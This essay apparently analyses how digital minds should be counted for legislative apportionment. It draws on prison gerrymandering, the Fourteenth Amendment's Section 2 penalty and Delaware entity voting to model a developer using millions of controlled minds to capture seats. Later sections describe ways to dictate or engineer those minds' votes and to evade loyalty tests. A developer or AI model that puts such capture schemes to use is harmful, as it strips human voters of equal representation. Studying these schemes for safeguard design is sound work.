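American courts disagree about whether a map may count prisoners where they are held. In *Calvin v. Jefferson County Board of Commissioners* (2016), prisoners made up almost 40 percent of a district in a Florida county. A federal court struck the plan down because the prisoners had no "representational nexus" with the official elected there. In *Davidson v. City of Cranston* (2016), prisoners made up about 25 percent of a city ward in Rhode Island. The trial court ordered a new map that did not count them, but the federal appeals court reversed. Herzig calls the case law scant and inconclusive.

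A developer could easily satisfy a test like the one in *Calvin*, which depends on whether the counted people have a real relationship with the representative. Prisoners seldom get much attention from the politicians in whose districts they are counted, but a developer could instruct ten million digital minds to write to A's legislators every week, ask for help with public offices and attend every online meeting.

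The Supreme Court took a broader view of residence in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). In the 1970 census, during the Vietnam War, the Census Bureau credited soldiers stationed overseas to their "home of record", the state they had declared on entering the service. It did the same for all overseas employees of the Defense Department in the 1990 census, and several states sued. The Court upheld the practice, saying that usual residence could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". Herzig would extend the idea to prisoners, and points out that foreign service officers typically spend 20 years of a 30-year career abroad. However, *Franklin* allowed the Bureau to count people by their ties without requiring it to. The Bureau quotes the decision in its September 2026 proposal to support its allegiance test, but according to Kajstura the proposal would still count prisoners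 where they are held.

Legislators seem to think of prisoners as belonging to their home districts. In a survey that Herzig cites, all 40 Indiana legislators who answered said that a prisoner from their district who was held elsewhere was more truly their constituent than a prisoner held in their district with no other ties to it. The sample is small, and the people legislators consider constituents may not be the ones they actually help. *Where Does a Prisoner Live* (2018), a law journal note, concludes that the earlier address, though imperfect, fits both voter equality and representational equality better than the prison does. The Indiana question would be hard to ask about most digital minds, because the legislator would have to know which district the mind was from.

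### Why a state cannot correct its own total

When a state reallocates prisoners to their home addresses, it changes its district lines but not its number of seats in Congress. That number depends on the Census Bureau's count, which still includes prisoners from other states. Pennsylvania reassigned 26,819 people among its districts after 2020, and its total population stayed at 13,002,700.

Suppose province A follows the same practice, and all 10 million digital minds run in one county where 100,000 humans live. If A draws its 55 districts from the raw census, that county fills 50.5 of them and the other 900,000 humans in the province share 4.5. A could correct this by spreading the minds evenly over its districts, so that the county fills 5.5 districts and the rest of the province 49.5. Voters in A would then have equal weight, but A would still have 55 seats and B 5.

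The province as a whole loses nothing from the correction, which may help explain why American states have been willing to reform on their own. A state would find it harder to vote for a rule that credited its prisoners to other states. Only the national census can make such a rule, and The Census Project's *The End Prison Gerrymandering Act* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina that would have the census count prisoners at their last usual residence before prison. The Redistricting Data Hub thinks that reallocation across state lines could move a House seat or two, though it can't say which way because the federal address data are not available. The stakes are fairly low because incarcerated adults are at most about 1.1 percent of the population in any of the 37 states that had not adjusted their figures, whereas digital minds are 91 percent of the population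 in province A.

So reallocation has to take place at a level above the controller. If A's government runs the minds, a provincial law cannot stop it from capturing seats in the national legislature. If the national government runs them, even a national rule does nothing about that country's weight in an international body that counts people. (States that conduct their own census have further ways to cheat.)

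### Five places where a digital mind could count

The national legislature could credit the developer's minds to the province where their servers are, where the developer has its registered office, where their users live, or where whoever they are copies of lives. It could also credit them to a national pool that belongs to no province. The results below come from applying each rule to the ten-province country.

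| Where the minds count | Circumstances | Seats for A | Seats elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server location | All servers in A | 55 | 5 each |
| Server location | Half in A, half in B | 30 | 30 for B, 5 for each of the rest |
| Developer's office | Office in A | 55 | 5 each |
| Users' addresses | Users spread evenly | 10 | 10 each |
| Users' addresses | Half the minds have users in A | 30 | 7.8 each |
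| Original's address | One original, from C | 5 | 55 for C, 5 for each of the rest |
| National pool | No seats for the pool | 10 | 10 each |
| National pool | Pool gets its own seats | 5 | 5 each, 50 for the pool |

Counting minds where their servers are is like counting prisoners at the prison, except that the controller has even more say over the location. Prison services already have a lot of discretion, and Kajstura notes that they move nearly 75 percent of prisoners between facilities before release. A developer could move 10 million minds overnight by copying files to another data center. Since a province that hosts all the minds gets 55 seats and one that hosts none gets 5, provincial politicians would offer the developer tax breaks, land and cheap power to have the minds there on census day. It might also be hard to say where a mind is if it runs on machines in two provinces at once.

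Counting minds at the developer's registered office would end this overnight traffic, but A would get 55 seats wherever the servers were. The seats would go to the province whose politicians most depend on the company. Companies can also change their registered office by filing papers, or set up a subsidiary in each province where they want more seats and assign some minds to it.

Crediting digital minds to their users' addresses looks better. If people all over the country employ digital minds as assistants, tutors or accountants, each mind is counted where its user lives. If the minds are spread evenly, each province keeps its original 10 seats. The user may also know the mind better than anyone else outside the company, and could speak up for it.

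But the user often benefits from the mind's work and gives it its orders, so crediting the mind to the user's province has some of the same flaw as the three-fifths clause. A person who rents a thousand minds would add a thousand inhabitants to the local count. The developer can also influence the distribution. If it gave away subscriptions in A until half of its minds had users there, A would get 30 seats. The census could limit this by crediting no more than one mind to each resident. Even if everyone in A then had a mind and nobody elsewhere did, A would get only 18 seats. But the rule would then leave 9 million of the 10 million minds uncounted, and it would not cover minds that work only for the developer.

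Crediting copies to the original's address works only if the original had a home. Suppose the 10 million minds are copies of an emulated woman who used to live in province C. Crediting them all to her old address would give C 55 seats, although C had no part in the copying. The developer chooses whom to copy, so it also chooses which province gains the seats. If the original is a system that the developer trained from scratch, its only address is the developer's, and the seats go back to A. Counting each group of copies as one person would prevent the windfall, whatever the address.

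### The national pool

A national pool applies at-large counting to the whole country. If the pool gets no seats, each province keeps its 10 seats, as it would if only humans were counted. The census then records the minds, which may help when the country budgets for courts or inspectors, but nobody in the legislature represents them.

If the pool does get seats, it has 50 of the 100, and the result depends on who fills them. If the digital minds fill them and vote as their developer wishes, they would give the developer half of the legislature. If all 7.5 million human voters filled them in a national election, A's voters would have a tenth of the say in the pool and 5 seats of their own, the same as the voters of every other province, so no province would gain. The minds would still have no representatives who depended on their support, and a developer with money for a national campaign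 could still try to win the seats that way.

With a pool, the developer cannot gain by moving servers, offices or customers, because no province's share depends on them. The developer could still gain if the rules made an exception for minds with a recognized home. It would then try to get its minds out of the pool by finding them recognized homes, and the rules for the exception would need as much care as the pool.

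The choice of address is more urgent for digital minds than for prisoners because more money depends on it. Kajstura explains that reallocating prisoners has little or no effect on federal funding, because most programs use complicated formulas instead of a fixed sum per resident. A basic income, however, is a fixed sum per person. If the country paid its $120 billion through provincial governments at $6,000 for every inhabitant counted, A would receive $66 billion and each other province $6 billion. Moving the minds to a national pool would take $60 billion away from A, and someone would then have to hold that money for the minds.

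### An address older than the custody

A prisoner's home address is useful because the prison service can choose which county to hold a prisoner in but cannot change where that person lived before the arrest. The Prison Policy Initiative concedes that people may not return to the exact address on file, but defends the address as a close approximation. That is good enough for a count, since the family and neighbors who gain a little representation are mostly people the prisoner knows.

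A digital mind that a developer creates has no home that predates the developer's control. The developer chooses the servers, the company structure, the customers and the original to copy, mostly before the mind exists. Only facts about the original's location can be older than that control. This is a serious difference, and better address records would not remove it.

One possible reply is that a mind could acquire a home later by declaring one, as a soldier declares a home of record. The country might let each mind name a province after living there for a period. But a soldier grew up somewhere before joining the army, while the developer may have built in the mind's fondness for province A. A declaration would be better evidence if the mind had spent several years working for itself, under contracts that the developer could not cancel. The copy who settled in B with a job and children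 would easily pass that test. Until a mind has such a history, the national pool seems the best place for it, because this removes the mind from the count at its place of control without inventing a home for it.

The prison analogy holds much better for uploads, meaning people whose minds continue as brain emulations. Suppose that, before any mass copying, 200,000 residents of province B become uploads and the developer runs them on its servers in A. A census that counted them at the servers would give A 12 seats and B 8. Crediting them to their last address in B would restore 10 each, and the developer in A would have had no influence over that address. The uploads might still have family and own houses in B, and B's legislators would have the same reasons to answer their letters as the Indiana legislators had for claiming their absent prisoners. The same argument applies to a digital mind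 that had lived independently in B for years before a company in A gained control of it.

Even a rule that credits people to their home address may make exceptions for long stays. Rhode Island kept prisoners with more than two years left to serve in the prison's count, and Connecticut does the same with people serving life without parole. Wessler and Kajstura object that decades in a cell do not make someone a member of the surrounding community. Their objection is stronger for uploads, because a controller that could wait out the deadline would eventually gain the count. Leaving an upload's home where it was until the upload freely moved would be safer, even if that took a century.

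A controller could still choose which former residents to run. If people in A had left brain scans when they died, a developer could start running them just before the census, and each would have a real last address in the province. With 100,000 of them, A would have 1.1 million of the country's 10.1 million inhabitants and 10.9 seats. The gain is small compared with 55 seats, and the supply of scans would limit it as long as each person counted only once.

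## Reducing representation when members are denied a voice

If digital minds are left out of the count or credited to a national pool, province A gets 10 seats whether it hosts ten million voiceless minds or none. Its seat count therefore gives nobody there a reason to care whether the minds have a say. A representation penalty goes further by cutting the counted population of a state or controller that denies its members the vote.

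The best-known example is Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1866 and the states ratified in 1868. No state has ever lost a seat under it, but its formula and the reasons it failed are still useful.

### The formula

Section 2 starts from a state's whole population. If a state denies the vote to male citizens aged 21 or over, or restricts their right to vote, "the basis of representation therein shall be reduced in the proportion" that those men bear to all its male citizens of that age. The rule covers elections for President, Congress and the main state offices. A state may withhold the vote for rebellion or "other crime" without losing population. Written as a formula:

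counted population = whole population × (1 − citizens denied the vote ÷ all citizens of voting age)

In an example from *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau* (2023), a ruling by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., a state with 100 people counts as 90 under Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment if it denies the vote to a tenth of its adult citizens. The section's restriction to men mattered little in 1866, when no state let women vote in general elections. Justice Alito's opinion in *Evenwel* treats the later amendments on women's suffrage and the voting age as having replaced the words "male" and "twenty-one".

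Suppose none of the 10 million minds in A can vote, and the country treats them all as citizens of voting age. A then has 10.75 million such citizens, and 93 percent of them have no vote, so its counted population falls by the same share, from 11 million to about 767,000. A gets 7.9 seats, and every other province gets 10.2.

| Minds in A, none voting | A's seats, full count | A's seats, minds left out | A's seats, Section 2 cut |
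|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 18.2 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 10 million | 55 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 million | 91.8 | 10 | 7.7 |

In the capture condition, the cut makes the entitlement added negative instead of zero, but the loss soon levels off. A loses 1.3 seats when the first million minds are added, another 0.8 with the next nine million, and less than 0.2 with the ninety million after that.

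A's counted population falls when the minds arrive because the formula multiplies its 750,000 voters by the ratio of its whole population to its adult citizens. Before they arrive, that ratio is 4 to 3. The minds all count as adults, so they push the ratio toward 1 and the counted population toward 750,000. At worst, A loses the seats that its children had added. That would hurt the province but would probably do little to deter a developer whose minds earn money.

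The literal text would deter even less, because it covers only citizens who are at least 21. A could refuse to make its minds citizens, or rely on their age, since the oldest is three. If the census still counted the minds as persons, A would get its 55 seats without penalty. Congress left out noncitizens deliberately. Zuckerman (1961), in *A Consideration of the History and Present Status of Section 2*, explains that New England's members insisted on keeping the seats their states drew from immigrants who could not vote. A version for digital minds would have to treat every counted mind without a vote as having been denied one, whatever its age or citizenship.

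The House had first passed a rule that if a state denied the vote to anyone because of race or color, everyone of that race would drop out of its count. Thomas Jenckes of Rhode Island objected that South Carolina could require voters to own fifty acres, which would disenfranchise the freed people without mentioning race. The final text therefore covers nearly every ground for denying the vote. Henry Raymond of New York thought that dropping a whole race over one excluded voter would discourage states from extending the vote gradually. Thaddeus Stevens, who presented the final version to the House, still preferred the original, harsher rule.

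Stevens has a point when it comes to digital minds. If A let half of its 10 million minds vote, the proportional cut would give it 39.5 seats, but a whole-class rule would keep it at 10 until every mind had a vote. Raymond's objection also applies, because a whole-class rule would give A no credit for enfranchising minds one by one as they proved independent. If no mind could vote, the whole-class rule would have the same effect as leaving the minds out of the count, so A would be no worse off.

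### Why no state has lost a seat

The first attempt to apply Section 2 failed at the counting stage. A House committee under James Garfield found nine kinds of state law that kept citizens from voting. Sixteen states excluded people by race, 24 excluded paupers or the insane, and 36 required a minimum period of residence. The 1870 census then recorded only 40,380 men, out of 8,314,805, whose right to vote a state had denied. That was less than half of one percent, and only 185 of them were in Louisiana.

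Hardly anyone believed these figures. The Secretary of the Interior told Congress that he gave them little credit. In the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau* (2024), the appeal from the Washington ruling, Judge Robert Wilkins recounts the history of the clause. He quotes the head of the 1870 census, who thought that whether a state had denied someone the vote was a mixed question of law and fact that census takers were not competent to decide.

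Even so, Garfield calculated that using the figures would take one seat each from Rhode Island and Arkansas. Arkansas had only 198 men on the list, but its population was just above the cutoff for a fourth seat. Congress ignored the list and apportioned by total population. In 1872 it passed a statute to cut the seats of any state that denied the vote in future, but did not specify who would do the counting. The only member who mentioned the provision in the House said it "can do no harm". Congress needed a second bill to correct the statute's reference to the wrong section of the amendment.

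The statute also applied the cut to a state's seats after apportionment, whereas the amendment applies it to the population beforehand. In the ten-province country, the statute's method would reduce A from 55 seats to 3.8 and leave 51 seats with no rule for allocating them.

Congress could write Section 2 partly because the former Confederate states had no members in 1866. After those states regained their seats, every attempt to enforce it failed. In 1901 the House voted 136 to 94 against having a committee find out which states denied the vote. A 1904 bill to take 19 seats from eleven Southern states died in committee, and so did a 1906 bill to take 37. Members from other regions also had seats to lose, since Massachusetts had a literacy test and Maine excluded paupers. Zuckerman worried that members of any congressional committee in charge of the cut would come to an understanding that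 "you stay out of my state and I'll stay out of yours".

The courts did not help challengers. Henry Saunders wanted to run for Congress statewide in Virginia, and argued that the state's poll tax and other voting rules shut out 60 percent of its people. On his reading of Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, Virginia was entitled to at most four seats instead of nine, so its nine districts were invalid. In *Saunders v. Wilkins* (1945), the Fourth Circuit held that this was a political question for Congress. The judges added that they had no figures on voting restrictions in other states, and no power to decide which states should receive the seats that Virginia would lose.

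The plaintiffs in the D.C. Circuit's *Lampkin v. Connor* (1966) included voters from Pennsylvania, Illinois and other states, who said that Southern states' undeserved seats diluted their votes. Other plaintiffs were citizens of Virginia, Mississippi and Louisiana who could not vote because of poll taxes and literacy tests. The court dismissed the case as premature because Congress had just acted against the same restrictions in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It left open a return to Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment if the act fell short. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the act, most recently in *Louisiana v. Callais*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*.

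Later plaintiffs lost because they could not show that the missing penalty had hurt them. Victor Sharrow argued that New York had lost six seats over three decades because nobody enforced Section 2. In *Sharrow v. Brown* (1971), the Second Circuit said that to show this he would have to estimate how many people each state kept from voting, which it called a "Herculean task". It also held that the Constitution did not require the Census Bureau to collect those figures.

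The group's expert in the 2024 case recalculated how House seats would be divided, but the only voter ID law he adjusted for was Wisconsin's. The D.C. Circuit found this too selective, because the group's own states might also lose population under the same method. Utah had been able to challenge a census method in 2002 because both sides agreed that it had lost a seat because of it. When the judges asked who could ever sue under Section 2, the government's lawyer said there was no obvious answer. Wilkins, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one that paraphrased the government's position as "Not it." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025 (Levitt 2025, *Citizens for Const. Integrity v. Census Bureau*).

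### Making the cut automatic

Apportionment of the US House already happens without a vote in Congress. The Secretary of Commerce reports each state's population, the President passes the figures on to Congress, and a fixed method assigns the 435 seats. A penalty could be one more step in that calculation. Senator Pat McNamara's 1957 bill came close to this, since a joint committee's findings would have taken effect after thirty days unless Congress voted to reject them.

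The Voting Rights Act had a trigger that did work. It suspended literacy tests in any state that used them if fewer than half of the people of voting age had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election, without requiring proof that a particular person had lost the vote. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in 2013 because it relied on decades-old figures, so a new trigger should use fresh data at every census.

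The trigger is simpler to apply to digital minds. Southern officials could disguise disenfranchisement with a literacy test, but if the law gives a class of minds no vote, the government only needs to count them. A constitution would have to include the rule before any province hosted many minds. Once A held 55 seats under a full count, its members could vote the penalty down, even if all nine other provinces supported it.

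Getting an accurate count is harder. A gains by exaggerating how many minds it has under a full count, and by hiding them under the cut. If it hid all 10 million under the cut, it would go from 7.9 seats back to 10. The figure therefore shouldn't come from A or from the developer. Asking the minds would not help much either, because a developer could build them to always keep quiet. Zuckerman proposed that census takers ask each citizen whether anyone had kept them from voting, and expected that some would keep quiet to protect their state's seats.

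An agency with its own access to data centers, hardware sales and power bills would do better. Governments may say this is too difficult, as the Census Director did in the *Lampkin* case. According to the Legal Defense Fund (1964), which brought the suit, Jaffe, a social scientist and expert for the plaintiffs, replied that the Census Bureau could measure denial of the vote with "even a fraction" of the effort it had put into unemployment statistics. He also worked out a sample apportionment. But if the national government runs the minds itself, its census agency has a stake too, and the count would need an outside check.

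The right to sue depends on the same data. If the agency published two seat tables after every census, one with the cut and one without, province B could see that ignoring the cut left it with 5 seats instead of 10.2. With such tables, Sharrow would not have faced a Herculean task. The law should allow any province that loses seats, and any voter in it, to sue before the new legislature meets. It should also return forfeited seats to the ordinary division among all ten provinces, so that no court has to decide where they belong, a question the Fourth Circuit refused to decide.

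### Who pays for the cut

A's human residents lose 2.1 of their 10 seats, and a vote in A becomes worth about 77 percent of a vote elsewhere. Many residents may have opposed the data centers, and the children never had a say. A similar objection applied in 1866, because the freed people would have lost representation along with the white voters who excluded them. Senator William Stewart of Nevada raised a related objection, asking why the South should be allowed to deny Black people the vote in return for giving up some seats if denying it was an outrage.

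Whether cutting A's representation is fair to its voters depends on who is responsible for denying the minds a voice. If A's government runs the minds, or A's legislature refuses them the vote, A's voters can replace the people who made that choice. If a national law denies the vote to all digital minds, A did not make that choice, and the cut penalizes it for having data centers.

A private developer has no seats to lose, so the cut affects it only through local politics. A's legislators might restrict its data centers to win back their two seats, or they might decide that its taxes are worth more. A harsher cut would mostly hurt A's residents, not the developer. If each voiceless mind canceled a tenth of a person, the developer's 10 million minds would cancel A's entire human population.

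It seems better to charge the developer directly. In the earlier stipend example, the developer made $2,000 a year on each mind, so a reliably collected annual charge above that amount would end the profit without reducing anyone's representation. But a developer can't give its minds the vote, so it could lower its bill only by running fewer of them, unless the law also waived the charge for minds it released from its control. Without that waiver, the charge would reduce the number of voiceless minds but do nothing for those that remained.

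### A vote in name only

Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment was meant to press states into letting freed men vote, which made sense because those men would have decided for themselves how to vote. With digital minds, the same pressure can help a controller who directs their votes. A can escape the cut by giving its 10 million minds the vote. Its counted population then returns to 11 million and it gets 55 seats, but the minds outvote its human voters by more than thirteen to one. A could also extend the vote to the minds gradually.

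| Minds in A allowed to vote | Seats for A | Minds' share of A's voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | None |
| 227,000 | 10 | 23% |
| 750,000 | 14.6 | 50% |
| 5 million | 39.5 | 87% |
| 10 million | 55 | 93% |

James G. Blaine warned of a similar problem when he opposed apportioning seats by voters. He thought states would drop their literacy requirements, let foreigners vote as soon as they declared an intention to become citizens, and so "cheapen suffrage everywhere". The proportional cut also rewards a state for adding voters. In Blaine's day those new voters could turn against the politicians who had enfranchised them, but A's new voters would be minds designed by the developer. A's legislators might still hesitate to hand their own seats to the developer's choice of candidate, though less so if they expected to be that candidate.

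The Fifteenth Amendment barred racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but fraud and violence kept most Black men in the South from voting, and Southern states kept their full representation. Representative Warren Keifer of Ohio, who wrote the 1906 bill, argued that Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment should apply however a citizen lost the vote, including through private intimidation. Zuckerman shows fairly convincingly that the Congress of 1866 meant it to cover only denials by the state.

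For digital minds, the law should adopt Keifer's broader rule, because someone other than the state may control them. If only the state's acts counted, a private developer could dictate ten million votes and A would keep all 55 seats. The law should therefore treat a vote that any controller dictates as a vote denied, which requires a way to recognize such votes.

Apportioning seats by votes cast would not solve the problem. Lawrence Schmeckebier, a scholar of apportionment whose proposal Zuckerman describes, wanted to divide House seats by turnout in the previous presidential election. This would have penalized the South for intimidation as well as for poll taxes. But a developer's minds would all vote. If two-thirds of human voters turned out, each province's humans would cast 500,000 votes, while A's humans and minds together would cast 10.5 million of the country's 15 million, giving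 A 70 seats.

If the law does treat dictated votes as denied, the cut tolerates some mistakes better than simply leaving controlled minds out of the census. Suppose inspectors wrongly certify 2 percent of the developer's minds, or 200,000, as independent voters. If the census counts those and leaves out the rest, A has 1.2 million counted inhabitants and 11.8 seats, so it gains seats when the inspectors are fooled. Under the cut, A gets 9.7 seats, still fewer than it had without any minds.

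The developer would have to get the inspectors to wrongly certify about 227,000 minds before A broke even. That threshold barely grows with the number of minds, because it can never exceed the number of humans in A who do not vote, which is 250,000. With 100 million minds, A would break even if the inspectors wrongly certified about one in 400.

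## Votes that someone else controls

A law that treats dictating someone's vote as denying them the vote needs a way to tell who decided how a vote was cast. Delaware has a simple version of this problem. About a dozen of its municipalities let nonresident property owners, including companies and trusts, vote in local elections, according to Delaware House Republicans (2026). A company has no political views of its own, so somebody else always decides how it votes.

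### Thirty-one companies and one voter

In June 2018, a property manager voted 31 times in a Newark, Delaware, referendum on a $27.6 million capital spending plan. The manager voted on behalf of 31 limited liability companies (LLCs), which one person can set up and own alone. Newark gave a vote to every LLC that owned property in the city. The plan passed by a wide margin, so the extra votes probably made no difference, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights*.

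State Representative John Kowalko proposed a limit, explaining in Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections* that a resident who also owned an LLC would have one vote in all, cast either for himself or for the company. The city had closed the loophole by June 2019, according to a Newark Post headline cited in a court brief by Free Speech For People (2026), which campaigns against corporate money in politics.

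### Fenwick Island

Fenwick Island is a Delaware beach town with about 400 full-time residents. Since 2008 its charter has given one vote to every registered owner of property in the town, "whether a natural person or artificial entity", though only Delaware entities qualify. An entity votes through an adult US citizen who holds a notarized power of attorney.

By October 2025, 214 entities had registered, making up about 12 percent of the town's voters. In the 2024 council election, 109 entities cast about 23 percent of the ballots, according to the ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026). On these figures, roughly half of the entities voted but only about a quarter of the humans, although the registration figures date from a year after the election. The winner with the fewest votes finished 55 votes ahead of the next candidate.

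Mayor Natalie Magdeburger told WHYY, in *"The stuff of science fiction"*, that most of the entities are family trusts that hold houses for estate planning. This makes the 109 votes less alarming than they sound. Nonresident owners have been able to vote in Fenwick Island since 1953, so a family that put its beach house into a trust may only be keeping a vote it already had.

The ACLU of Delaware sued in December 2025 under a clause of the state constitution whose full text is "All elections shall be free and equal." Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the suit on 26 May 2026. In *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (2026), he reasoned that an election is free when nobody intimidates or improperly influences the voters, and equal when every ballot has the same effect. The ACLU had not alleged interference with anyone's vote, and an entity's ballot counted for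 no more than a human's. He called a small town under the control of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "the stuff of science fiction", and left the policy to legislators.

The ACLU appealed. The town canceled its August 2026 election because too few candidates stood. The Delaware Supreme Court heard argument on 23 September and paused the case on 13 November so that legislators could consider House Bill 430, a constitutional amendment under which "Only natural persons may vote". The ACLU of Delaware lists no ruling since then.

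The bill passed on 30 June 2026, but the next General Assembly must pass it again, by two-thirds of each house, before it takes effect. In its *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026), the ACLU of Delaware warns that this may not happen before June 2028. The town expects its next contested election in August 2027, so companies and trusts may well vote in that one too.

Delaware Public Media's *Measures on elections and voting that did* (2026) quotes an opponent of the amendment who objected to taxing an entity's property while giving it no vote. State Senator Bryan Townsend replied that a vote must depend on being "a natural person with a tie to the community". A country that copied this wording would probably bar every digital mind, however independent. This would prevent capture in the same way as counting only humans, and would have the same drawback.

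### One vote per entity or one per owner

The charter has a rule against multiple voting, but people disagree about what it forbids. It tells officials to follow the principle of "one person/entity, one vote". A voter who qualifies "by ownership of two or more parcels of real property" "shall be entitled to only one vote". Magdeburger, speaking to CoastTV, gave the example of a business that owns 20 parcels and still has one vote. That example does not settle the case of one person who owns 20 businesses with one parcel each.

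Free Speech For People says such a person gets 20 votes, and could get them all from a single house by giving each company a share of it. A resident with one LLC would get two votes. Virginia Law Weekly disagrees, saying the clause closed the Newark loophole and one person cannot cast a separate vote on behalf of each of several companies. Karsnitz did not have to decide the question.

The wording seems to favor Free Speech For People's reading, because the charter limits each voter to one vote and the registered voter is the company itself. If this reading is right, an owner with 56 companies could have reversed the result for the last council seat in 2024. The owner would not have needed 56 houses, because the charter sets no minimum share of a property that a company must own.

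The Delaware General Assembly's bill *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Seaford* (2023) combined almost the same phrase with a check on owners. Each entity would have had to certify its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. Officials would have compared the names with the voter lists, and entities with common owners would have shared one vote. The drafters evidently thought that several votes for one owner would violate the principle, but did not trust the phrase alone to prevent them. The House voted 22–18 for the bill, short of the two-thirds it needed, then passed it 35–6 the next day, according to LegiScan's *DE HB121* (2023). It died in a Senate committee.

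The table compares a cap per entity with a cap per ultimate owner.

| Situation | Votes with a cap per entity | Votes with a cap per ultimate owner |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns 20 parcels | 1 | 1 |
| One person owns 31 companies with property, as in Newark | 31 | 1 |
| One person splits a house among 20 companies | 20 | 1 |
| Twenty people split a house among 20 companies | 20 | 20 |

A cap on votes per entity works only if entities are hard to create, and in Delaware they are easy to create. The state has over 2 million business entities, about twice as many as people. If the cap applies to each ultimate owner instead, additional companies give their owner no more votes. If the owner's personal vote also counts toward the cap, as Kowalko proposed, even the first company gives the owner no extra vote.

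Suppose the developer in province A can tell its 10 million digital minds how to vote. It would direct 10 million votes in a province with 750,000 human voters if each mind had a vote, but only one if each ultimate owner had a vote.

The developer would then try to hide its ownership. The Seaford bill's definition of a beneficial owner comes from federal banking rules, which cover anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. A developer with thousands of small shareholders may have no 25 percent owner to report. It could divide its minds among 10,000 subsidiaries and name a different employee as the manager of each, which would give it 10,000 votes. That is about 1 percent of A's electorate, so even a cap per owner that can be evaded this way would work much better than a cap per entity. If the managers already vote in A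 and their own votes count toward the cap, the developer gains no votes.

Applying the cap to digital minds can deprive them of representation. This does not happen in Delaware when 31 companies share a vote, because a company has no interests apart from those of the people behind it. Under the cap, ten million digital minds would share one vote, which their developer would cast. This is acceptable only because the developer would have cast the other votes too, so the cap should end for each mind when the developer's control over it ends.

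### Votes in proportion to workforce

Some election rules give larger owners or employers more votes. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed a water storage district to give landowners votes in proportion to their land, because the district did little except supply farms with water and its costs fell mainly on the landowners. Free Speech For People points out that Fenwick Island is not that kind of district, because it has a police force, taxes and zoning. In 1974 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a Dover rule that weighted votes on an annexation by the value of each voter's real estate.

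The City of London, the financial district with its own local government, gives businesses votes according to the size of their workforce. Hundreds of thousands of people work there, but fewer than 10,000 live there. Under the City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002, a business with up to nine workers appoints one voter, and a business with 10 to 50 workers appoints one for every five. A larger business appoints ten, plus one for every 50 workers above the first 50. A bank with 1,000 workers appoints 29 voters.

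If province A adopted this scale and counted digital minds as workers, the developer could appoint about 200,000 voters. The scale gives larger firms fewer voters per worker so that they do not dominate, but this means a firm can gain voters by splitting up. If the developer put each mind in its own company and found an address for every company, it could appoint 10 million voters. A scale based on workforce would therefore need a rule that treats all companies with the same ultimate owner as one, and even then the developer could appoint more voters by running more minds.

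The appointed workers in the City of London cast their own ballots, but their employer chooses which workers to appoint. A developer that chose the voters from among its digital minds could pick those that already agreed with it.

### Instructions, threats and engineered loyalty

The only way to control a company's vote is to instruct the person who casts it. A digital mind might have opinions about an election, which would give its controller other ways to influence how it votes.

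The simplest way to control someone else's vote is to tell them how to cast it. The Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) stresses that humans cast the votes of trusts and companies. The ACLU of Delaware replies that the human in the booth owes duties to the entity, so the vote belongs to the entity. The ACLU's approach is better for digital minds, because what matters is who has the right to decide the vote, not who marks the ballot. If a mind's contract or operating rules require it to vote as the developer orders, the vote is the developer's and an owner cap should apply.

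Instructions are also relatively easy to prove, because there is usually a message, a contract clause or a witness. A country could lift the cap for minds whose controllers had given up the right to instruct them, and fine any controller that kept instructing them.

A developer that can delete a digital mind, or stop hosting it, may control its vote without giving orders, because the mind knows what the developer wants and what might happen if it votes differently. Tenants once had a similar problem with their landlords, and Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872 partly to protect them. A secret ballot would protect a digital mind less well, because the developer could read its memory after the election. To prevent this, the mind could vote on an independent machine that erased its memory of the vote before returning the mind to the developer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar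 for digital inspectors, which would search private computers, report whether they had found a crime and forget everything else.

Erasing the memory would not stop the developer from copying the mind before the election, giving the copy the same ballot paper and watching how it voted. Bostrom and Shulman note that the results of experiments on exact copies would apply to the whole group of copies. A developer could therefore predict votes that it was never allowed to see.

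Secret ballots therefore also need protected hosting, a guarantee that an independent host will keep the mind running, unaltered, however it votes. At the earlier figure of $1,000 a year for each mind, hosting all 10 million would cost $10 billion a year. The bill would be much smaller if the guarantee covered only minds that the developer had stopped hosting, and some of those could earn enough to pay for themselves. The developer might object that running a mind in someone else's data center would expose the developer's trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society may have to restrict AIs from selling the valuable intellectual property they embody. A host could address most of this concern by running the mind without releasing its code.

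The word "unaltered" matters because a developer could also reprogram a mind before an election. To guard against this, Bostrom and Shulman propose keeping saved earlier versions of a mind, which could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. If a developer turned a skeptical mind into a loyal supporter in October, the version saved in September could veto the change.

This safeguard does not work against engineered loyalty, a mind's support for its controller that comes from how it was built rather than from orders or threats. A mind devoted to the developer from the start has no skeptical September version. Even if the developer gave up its right to instruct the minds, handed all 10 million to an independent host and let them vote in secret, they would still elect its candidates. An owner cap would no longer apply, because the developer would no longer own them.

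### Why a test for dissent misfires

An election authority could try to detect engineered loyalty by checking how often digital minds vote against their developer. For example, it could give the developer's minds sealed ballots on measures where the developer has taken a public position, and stop counting their votes if fewer than one in ten dissent.

Many human groups would fail this test. Married couples often vote alike, and so do members of a party, a union or a congregation. Copies of one mind might fail simply because they are copies. Minds may also agree with their developer because they share an interest. A mind that runs in A's data centers has a good reason to oppose a tax on data centers, just as a miner may side with the mine's owner against a law that would close the mine. The test would take the vote from minds that had thought about the tax and reached the same conclusion as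 the developer.

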